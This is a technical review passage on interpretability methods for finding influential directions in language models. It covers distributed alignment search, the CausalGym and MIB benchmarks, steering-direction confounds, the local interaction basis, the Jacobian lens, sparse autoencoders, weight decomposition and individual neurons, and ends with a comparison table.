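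A direction can be right even if its effect exceeds that of the whole state, as it does for the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated. But such an excess means that a larger effect is not better evidence for a direction. This probably also holds for causal basis extraction, although Tanyel and Ayvaz studied swaps between inputs rather than ablation.

### Why the map has to be simple

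Distributed alignment search uses only rotations, which are linear. The theory behind it does not require linearity, and a network might well encode a variable nonlinearly, so that no rotation can isolate it. It therefore seems natural to allow more flexible maps between the hidden state and the causal model.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the map and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm. Roughly, a powerful enough map can recover the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and, after a swap, produce a hidden state that leads to the required output. A perfect score would then result from the map's computation and give no information about the network.

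Researchers therefore have to decide in advance how complicated a map they will accept, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose. Some evidence favors linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do, and some language model features need several dimensions. This evidence is limited, because a search restricted to linear subspaces would probably miss a nonlinear variable.

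A person can propose a sensible algorithm as the causal model for two-digit addition, but nobody knows what to propose for a network that predicts protein shapes. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the causal model from the network. They assume that many neurons share the same causes and effects because a small number of hidden factors connect them. To identify each factor, they also assume that some neurons influence only that factor and that some respond only to it. They tested the approach on simulated systems with known answers and on a network that does arithmetic.

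### What the benchmarks show

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks. In a typical task, the base sentence begins "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source begins "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Each method learns a direction from 400 examples. The benchmark then patches along that direction on 100 new examples and measures how far the log-odds move towards the source's verb. The overall score is the average across layers of the result at each layer's best position in the sentence.

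They also ran a control that replaced the two correct answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the task score minus the control score, as it is for probes. The table shows averages over all tasks for two of the nine Pythia models.

| Method | Effect, 410M | Selectivity, 410M | Effect, 6.9B | Selectivity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 10.24 | 3.96 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
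| Linear probe | 3.69 | 4.20 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 3.22 | 3.33 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Distributed alignment search has the largest effect by a wide margin. It is less selective than the linear probe in both models, and less selective than the difference of means in the larger one, because it can also make the models produce "dog" and "give" on demand. Arora and colleagues suggest that much of its advantage comes from using the model's output during training, which no other method does.

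The published scores also need a correction. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code passes the word positions of the base and source sentences in the wrong order, which matters in 19 of the 29 tasks. After they fixed it, probes and differences of means had nearly as much effect on those tasks as patching the whole hidden state. Distributed alignment search still had a larger effect than patching the whole state, or using any other method, on all 19 tasks at each of the five model sizes they re-ran. The correction narrows the gap, and their theory attributes this kind of remaining excess to the training objective.

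The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, mostly measures how often a patched model gives the answer that a causal model predicts. This accuracy score partly hides when a direction's effect is too large, because it can't exceed 100% however far the direction moves the logits. Distributed alignment search did best on MIB at locating variables. Some of MIB's pairs are a harder test, because the patch must change one attribute of a thing, such as the language of a city, while keeping its other attributes the same. Copying the whole hidden state fails completely on these pairs because it replaces all the attributes at once. Success on them is better evidence that a subspace isolates a variable than a large effect is.

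AxBench, another benchmark from 2025, tests whether a method can detect a concept in text and steer a model's writing towards it. Difference-of-means directions were among the best at detection, and prompting beat every other method at steering.

These results favour starting with the difference of means. It takes little compute, it involves no search for a large effect, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that its effect usually stays close to that of the whole hidden state. A more elaborate search should improve on it in some way other than producing a larger effect.

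### Directions that follow the answer's letter

A difference of means can still pick up the wrong variable. In August 2026, Gao, Peng and colleagues showed this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* for *steering*, which adds a direction to a model's hidden states to push it towards some behaviour.

They gave four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters multiple-choice questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They built a direction by averaging the differences between hidden states for matched situations with different answers. At this stage, A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept the direction fixed and changed what the letters meant. A direction for the concept "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected", while a direction for the letter should still favour C.

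The table shows how much steering changed the models' scores, in log-likelihood, after subtracting the effect of random directions. The first column of figures is for the original letters and the second is for the meanings.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift by letter | Shift by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
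| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under every lettering except the original, the direction's effect depends more on the letter than on the meaning, and in two cases it pushes the models away from the intended meaning. It appears to steer the models very well on social norms only with the original lettering.

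Gao and colleagues traced the effect to a small part of the steering direction. They used gradients to find the subspace that most affects the models' choice between letters. The part of the direction inside that subspace had only 15.4% of the direction's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing that part did not make the rest of the direction follow meaning any better. Directions built from hidden states at the end of the situation, before the model had read the answer options, had almost no letter effect.

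The pattern does not always hold. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, three of the models followed the letters, but Qwen followed the meaning. On a third dataset, which labels actions as bad, acceptable or good, the combined results followed the meaning under all five new letterings.

A steering direction can also affect multiple-choice answers differently from open-ended ones. Gao and colleagues tested published steering directions on two Llama 2 chat models. The direction for refusing requests produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but no increase in refusals in open-ended answers. The direction for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, showed the opposite pattern.

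## What other methods find influential directions without labels?

Causal basis extraction tests a direction by ablating it, so it has to recompute the output for every candidate. Derivatives take less computation, because one backward pass, as used in training, is enough to calculate how a small change along any direction would affect one output number. Several methods therefore look for influential directions in the Jacobian, the matrix of these derivatives. Others learn a large dictionary of directions or decompose the network's weights. None of these methods needs labelled examples, but they define importance differently, so they find different directions.

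### The local interaction basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, proposed a method that starts at the last layer and works backwards. At each layer, it does the following:

1. Find the principal components of the hidden states.
2. Drop the components with almost no variance and rescale the rest to a variance of 1, which whitens the data.
3. For every input, compute the derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to every direction in this layer.
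4. Stack all these derivatives into one tall matrix and take its right singular vectors as the new directions.
5. Drop the directions whose singular values are near zero, and scale the others by their singular values.

The fourth step finds the direction **v** with the largest average squared response, E[‖J**v**‖²], then the next largest at right angles to it, and so on. This is nearly the whitened version of the small-change formula for influence, but it measures the effect on the next layer rather than the output and isn't weighted by the output's probabilities. Because the variance is already equal in every direction, a single matrix calculation gives all the directions, without a search that could stop at a local maximum. The directions are perpendicular in the whitened coordinates but generally not in the original ones.

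In the earlier example with an ignored coordinate of variance 9 and a used coordinate of variance 1, the method would keep only the used coordinate, whereas causal basis extraction mixes the two.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the local interaction basis on small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Across five models, PCA returned about 14 directions in the middle layer that seemed to have no effect on the output, while the local interaction basis returned three. Its directions were not clearly easier to understand than the principal components. These networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, and in four of the five models the local interaction basis directions were no more likely to follow a single frequency.

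The results were better for a network that sorts the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. At each layer, the method found one direction that carried almost all of the distinction between animals and vehicles. In the final layer, this direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the network's full output. PCA spread the distinction over several directions.

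The researchers then set the component along this direction to its average for the true group, animal or vehicle. The network's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This edit gives the network part of the right answer, so the gain shows that later layers use the direction roughly as the researchers had guessed.

The method had little success on GPT-2 small. A word's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the four highest-ranked directions. Most of the others had no clear meaning, and the researchers found them about as hard to interpret as principal components. They had also hoped that each direction would affect only a few directions in the next layer. With either the new directions or principal components, they could remove 80% to 95% of these connections before the model's loss rose by 0.1, and the new method's advantage was slight and noisy.

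They suspect that the method failed because it allows no more features than dimensions. Causal basis extraction has the same limit. A ranking by influence may also start with directions that are real but uninteresting, as the position directions show. GPT-2 gives the first position in a text an unusually large hidden state, so any direction that marks that position will affect much of the later computation.

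### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that works on much larger models. They work at Anthropic, and they wanted to find concepts that a model could put into words, even if it never does so in the text at hand. The *Jacobian lens* uses one matrix per layer,

J̄ₗ = E[ ∂**h**_final,t′ / ∂**h**ₗ,t ]

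where t is a position in the text and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over both positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The lens then reads a hidden state as

JacobianLensₗ(**h**) = softmax( U · Norm(J̄ₗ**h**) )

where Norm is the model's own final rescaling step. The formula resembles the tuned lens, but the matrix comes from derivatives instead of training, and there is no learned offset. For the main experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took derivatives of the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.

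Each row of UJ̄ₗ is a direction that corresponds to one token in the vocabulary. Pushing the hidden state along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. Each direction can therefore be named without labelled data, but only if the concept fits in a single token. There are more directions than the hidden state has dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal.

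Computing the matrix takes one backward pass per dimension of the hidden state for each prompt. With 5,000 dimensions and 1,000 prompts, that is five million passes, though they can run in large batches. In Anthropic's tests, a lens computed from ten prompts did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of two concepts in a hidden state. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the directions for the concepts, and let **c** hold the two coefficients that best describe the hidden state in terms of those columns. If **c**′ is **c** with its entries exchanged, the edited state is

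**h**′ = **h** + V(**c**′ − **c**)

Fitting both coefficients together accounts for the overlap between the directions. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (2, 0). Projecting the state onto the "ant" direction gives 1.2, as if the state contained some "ant". Fitting both together gives 2 for "spider" and 0 for "ant". Exchanging these coefficients changes the state to (1.2, 1.6), which lies entirely along the "ant" direction.

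One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. Swapping it with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the answer implied by the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

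Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, so the model seems to work out the animal first and then use it to find the number of legs. If the "spider" direction worked only because it contains some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another experiment separated the information a model uses from information that is only present in its hidden states. The researchers found a direction for a concept without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the same intermediate concept. They split this direction into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part had only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it produced the expected answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers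 also held the concept's lens components at their original values. Most of the hidden state's information about the concept therefore had little effect on these answers except through the smaller part.

Whether the model uses a direction can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, and the lens showed the name of the language in every task. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one almost always changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but had almost no effect when it had to continue the passage, which it still did in Spanish. The comparison used only eight passages, but the difference between tasks was very large. An influence score computed on ordinary text would mostly reflect tasks like continuing the passage, and could rank the direction low.

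### Derivatives or regression?

The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the Jacobian lens at every depth, as expected from its training. But on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens recovered those concepts most reliably and the tuned lens least. When a question required the model to think of Mars and then of its colour, the tuned lens already showed "red" at the layers where the Jacobian lens still showed "Mars".

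On two-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept also changed the output about twice as much as ablating the tuned lens's direction, measured by KL divergence. This is weaker evidence than the swaps because the Jacobian lens chooses directions by their effect on the output, which partly guarantees a larger effect, whereas a successful swap has to produce one particular new answer.

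In one of the outside commentaries that Anthropic collected on the work (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggests why the two lenses differ. Training a linear map to predict a later state is a form of regression, which picks up whatever tends to accompany a feature. If an earlier layer represents basketball, the final layer will probably also hold related ideas that later layers have added. A derivative measures what would change if the representation of basketball were slightly stronger and everything else stayed the same.

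*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses Stein's lemma to show that the two methods can agree exactly. If the hidden states follow a normal distribution and the later state is a smooth function of the hidden state, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear regression. On this account, correlations among the coordinates of the hidden state do not make the two methods differ.

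But in a transformer, the later state also depends on hidden states at other positions. Suppose it equals *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are components at the current word and an earlier word. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Regression on *a* alone gives a slope of 1.8, because *b* tends to rise with *a*. The derivative with respect to *a* is 1, because it holds *b* fixed. Nanda's explanation applies here even though every variable is normally distributed.

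Real hidden states are also far from normally distributed. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the argument from Stein's lemma for this reason, noting that transformers tend to have a few coordinates with extremely large values. Yan and colleagues include a correction for non-normal data. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the errors from curvature and from non-normal data both grow as the chosen layer gets further from the final one, which may be why the lens gives poor readings in early layers.

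Belrose and colleagues ran causal basis extraction on the tuned lens. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from its offset. The offset is the same for every input, so ablating a direction can't change it. At those layers, causal basis extraction would mostly rank directions by their effect on the logit lens, whose readings there make little sense.

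### What an average derivative leaves out

A derivative measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose a feature *a* is 0 on some inputs and 1 on others, and a later layer computes sigmoid(20(*a* − 0.5)). Switching the feature on changes the result from almost exactly 0 to almost exactly 1. But the slope at both values is only 0.0009, so the Jacobian misleadingly shows almost no effect. Regression gives a slope of almost 1, and mean ablation would also show that the network uses the feature.

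Averaging the derivatives can hide a feature too. Suppose a push along **v** raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers them by 1 in the other half, perhaps because some contexts contain a negation. The average derivative is zero, so the Jacobian lens misses the feature. Influence does not cancel this way, because a KL divergence is positive whichever way the output moves. If the two answers are about equally likely and the variance along **v** is 1, the small-change formula gives an influence of 0.125 nats.

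Ostrow and colleagues write the size of the averaged effect as a product:

‖J̄**v**‖ = *a*(**v**) · ρ_τ(**v**) · ρ_c(**v**)

The first factor is the average strength of the response. The second, between 0 and 1, measures how consistent the response is across later positions, and the third measures how consistent it is across contexts. In the negation example, the third factor is zero. The lens therefore gives more weight to concepts with a stable effect, such as the topic of a document, than to a strong signal whose effect varies.

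This product does not include the variance of the hidden states. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens ranks highly can account for almost none of the variance or almost all of it. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the lens directions active at any moment never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. A search by influence would rank such low-variance directions lower than the lens does, because influence grows with variance.

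Another limitation is that a few strong derivatives can dominate the average. When Yan and colleagues kept only the strongest 20% of position pairs, the intermediate concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens at an average of 22.1 layer-position combinations per prompt, up from 18.7. The remaining pairs seem to add mostly noise.

An attempt to repeat the results on GPT-2 failed. The logit lens recovered the model's own next token better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that the Jacobian lens was the worst next-token predictor through most of Sonnet 4.5. A second test was more damaging because it covered words up to five positions ahead, which the Jacobian lens should help to predict. On GPT-2 small, it was still 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens at every distance. Using five times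 as many prompts did not help, and leaving out the first positions of each text helped only partly.

GPT-2 may be a poor model for testing the Jacobian lens. The logit lens works unusually well on it, and small models may do little of the silent multi-step reasoning that the Jacobian lens reveals. Neither test included a search for intermediate concepts. However, Nanda and two junior researchers reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts. So the method works beyond Anthropic's own models, but it is unclear how large a model it needs.

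### Changing the measure changes the directions

An exploration of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, came closer to the aim of causal basis extraction. The researcher looked for the directions with the strongest effects at each layer, whether or not they matched a token, and began with the singular vectors of an averaged Jacobian. Which directions were strongest depended heavily on how the effects were measured.

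Steering along the handful of directions that seemed to change Gemma's final hidden state the most did very little. Gemma's final rescaling step shrinks some coordinates about 30 times more than others, so a large change in the hidden state can have little effect on the output.

Measuring the change in the logits removed that problem, but in early layers the top directions now added a tiny amount to the logits of a huge number of tokens, many of which never occurred in the researcher's sample of text. This measure treats all logits equally, which amounts to assuming that every token is equally likely.

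The researcher then weighted each token by its probability, which gives the response factor in the influence formula. A few extreme contexts dominated the average, so the final measure averages the square root of this quantity over contexts. The square root favours directions with widespread effects. A direction that shifts the output by 1 nat on 1% of tokens has the same influence as one that shifts it by 0.01 nats everywhere, but averaging the square roots gives the second a score ten times as high.

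With this measure, a single matrix calculation can't find the direction, so the researcher had to search for it, as Belrose and colleagues did. Searches from three starting points nearly always ended at very similar directions, and in the middle layers the directions were almost identical. This is encouraging for causal basis extraction, whose results may depend on the starting point. However, the Gemma search used only the response to small pushes, whereas influence also depends on the variance along the direction, which can add more peaks where a search could stop.

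The directions were stable but did not correspond to single concepts. Steering one way along the strongest direction at layer 30 pushed text towards British spelling, personal experience and old-fashioned storytelling, while steering the opposite way pushed it towards American business language. An article about an English village went on to discuss its medieval manor in the first case and its growing economy in the second. Steering along the second direction pushed text towards either academic and bureaucratic prose or a mixture of childish and adult slang. A rental contract steered towards slang forbade pets "no matter how cute they are".

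The researcher studied only these two directions in detail and suggests that the first tracks the kind of document the model is reading. That would affect nearly every word, so it makes sense that a search for influential directions would find it. But the direction also combines spelling, subject and tone, which a person would normally treat as separate features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the hidden state has dimensions, and describes each hidden state with only a few of them. In its basic form it computes

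**f** = ReLU(W_enc**h** + **b**_enc),  **ĥ** = W_dec**f** + **b**_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of **f** says how strongly one dictionary feature is active, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction it adds to the reconstruction **ĥ**. Training minimises

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where λ sets how heavily the loss penalises activity. The directions need not be perpendicular, so the dictionary can represent more features than there are dimensions.

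This loss doesn't depend on what later layers do with the hidden state. Like PCA, an ordinary sparse autoencoder may therefore devote much of its dictionary to information the network never uses. *End-to-end* versions replace the first term with the KL divergence between the model's output on **h** and its output on **ĥ**. One variant also requires the later hidden states to match, since the model could otherwise produce the same output through different computations.

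Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2 small's hidden states along features from ordinary and end-to-end autoencoders and compared the effects on the output. When the autoencoders used about 30 features at a time, purely end-to-end features changed the output least, although one would expect end-to-end features to influence it more than ordinary ones. Features from the variant that also matches later layers had less effect than ordinary ones for short pushes, and about the same for long ones. Within every type, features had more influence when the autoencoder used fewer of them at a time.

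The researchers suspect that end-to-end features point more evenly in all directions, and GPT-2 responds less to pushes away from the directions in which its hidden states usually vary. They also caution that comparing autoencoders that use the same number of features may be unfair, because end-to-end versions preserve more of the model's performance with that number. I would add that the training goal measures how well the whole set of features preserves the output, not how influential each feature is, and many weak features can preserve the output as well as a few strong ones. The researchers also pushed along features that were inactive in the given text, so they measured how the model responds to each direction, not how much it normally varies along it.

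Features that respond very selectively to one thing may have only modest effects. The name directions that Munigety ablated in GPT-2 small came from a sparse autoencoder, and ablating them had little effect on the model's accuracy. The more selective a feature was for its name, the less effect ablating it tended to have (a correlation of −0.56). Fifteen of these features together explained only 31% of the variance in the hidden state, compared with 99.7% for the whole dictionary, so the model had plenty of other information to use.

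Munigety also tested prompts with different wording or new names. The features' effects weakened substantially, even where the features still responded as before. A monitor built on such a feature could keep working after the feature was no longer very useful for explaining how the model chooses its answer. The attention head that contributed most to the task kept nearly all of its effect after rewording.

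A feature that responds selectively may also be mislabeled. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that respond much more to written reasoning than to other text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the tokens that activated it most into text with no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. For each remaining feature, a language model wrote passages that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate it. None of the features they examined met all of their criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

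The penalty on activity can produce this result. Suppose reasoning always adds 1 along one direction, because of a recurring word such as "wait", and also adds small random amounts along 100 other directions, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two parts have the same average squared length. If the dictionary contains exactly these directions and λ is 0.4, the best code shrinks every component by 0.2 and sets any component smaller than that in size to zero. The component along the first direction falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length, while the part spread over the other 100 directions keeps about 1%. Ma and colleagues prove a general version, in which the loss becomes exponentially worse as the number of directions grows.

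Their finding is about what the features represent, not whether the network uses them. A feature that detects the word "wait" might still affect the next sentence. In a small steering experiment, though, pushing along the selected features barely changed the models' benchmark scores.

### Taking the weights apart

Every method so far breaks up hidden states. A newer approach breaks up the weights that act on them. *Stochastic parameter decomposition*, from 2025, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

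W = **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction, **v**ᵢ, and writes to another, **u**ᵢ. A part can only affect the output if the network computes something with it, whereas a hidden state may contain information that the network never uses. For each input, a small trained network estimates the importance gᵢ of every part, from 0 to 1. One aim of training is to make as few parts as possible important.

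To check the estimates, the method multiplies each part by a random number between gᵢ and 1. An essential part has gᵢ = 1 and stays unchanged, while a part with gᵢ = 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear. The network's output should hardly change. This is a stricter test than removing one part at a time, because the output must hold steady when any combination of supposedly unimportant parts is partly or fully removed.

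The earlier network with two copies of z shows why combinations of weight parts matter. If a separate part writes each copy, removing either part alone hardly changes the output, but removing both changes it by 1 bit. The parts therefore cannot both have an importance of zero.

Random removal may still miss the problem. If both parts have an importance of zero, the random multipliers will seldom both be small, so the average divergence is only about 0.013 bits. An adversarial version from 2026 instead searches for the most damaging combination of multipliers that the importance estimates allow. In this network, it would set both multipliers to zero and find the full 1 bit of divergence.

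One could test a causal basis in a similar way. If the low-ranked directions don't matter, ablating any combination of them should barely change the output.

The stricter test is harder to apply because the method has to learn both the parts and their importance for every input. So far, the clearest evidence that the method recovers real mechanisms comes from toy models whose mechanisms researchers already knew.

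### Back to individual neurons

Most of these methods assume that single neurons are poor units of explanation. A neuron here is one of the numbers output by the nonlinear function inside a feed-forward block. Bushnaq and colleagues presented this assumption as settled in 2024, because researchers had found many neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

Two studies from late 2026 cast doubt on it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable on their own. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job if you count positive and negative activations separately. For example, if a neuron activates positively on legal language and negatively on recipes, its role is clear only when you separate the two.

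In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes to two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could therefore contribute to several concepts across a large body of text and still have a clear meaning in any one passage.

These findings are compatible with the idea that features in the residual stream can lie along any direction. Unlike the residual stream, a feed-forward block favours the neuron axes, because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

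Each neuron also writes to the residual stream along one fixed direction. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of 12 layers, so a researcher could test 36,864 directions without having to search for them. These directions aren't perpendicular, and there are more of them than the residual stream has dimensions. Even if a neuron has a clear meaning, later layers may not use what it writes, so the researcher would still need to test each direction with an ablation or a swap.

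### The methods side by side

The table compares these methods with causal basis extraction and with two from earlier sections that need labels or a chosen concept.

| Method | What it optimises | Needs labels? | Orthogonal directions? | Cost | Best validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal basis extraction | Change in output when one direction is ablated | No | Yes | One search per direction, or 24,576 directions for Pythia 410M | Rank correlation of 0.89 between effects on the lens and on the model at one layer |
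| Local interaction basis | Effect on the next layer after whitening | No | Only after whitening | About 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor for GPT-2 small's derivatives | Isolated the animal–vehicle distinction in small image networks |
| Jacobian lens | Nothing; it averages derivatives | No, but it can only name single tokens | No | One backward pass per dimension per prompt | Swaps gave the predicted new answer in 54% to 70% of trials |
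| Sparse autoencoder | Reconstruction with few active features | No | No | Training a large dictionary for each layer | Ablating name features in GPT-2 small lowered the preference for the matching name |
| End-to-end sparse autoencoder | Preserving the output with few active features | No | No | As above, plus running the later layers during training | Features change the output more than evenly distributed random directions |
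| Weight decomposition | Few important parts, with all others removable together | No | No | Training the parts and the importance estimates | Recovered known mechanisms in toy models |
| Individual neurons | Nothing; the network supplies them | No | No | No search, but each neuron needs interpreting | About 90% have one main job in one open model |
| Amnesic probing with LEACE | Erasing a property with the least change to hidden states | Yes | No | One calculation from labelled hidden states | More damage to BERT than random erasure, repaired by restoring the labels |
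| Distributed alignment search | Matching the output that a causal model predicts after a swap | Yes, through the causal model | Yes | Gradient training for each proposed variable | Best at locating variables on the MIB benchmark |
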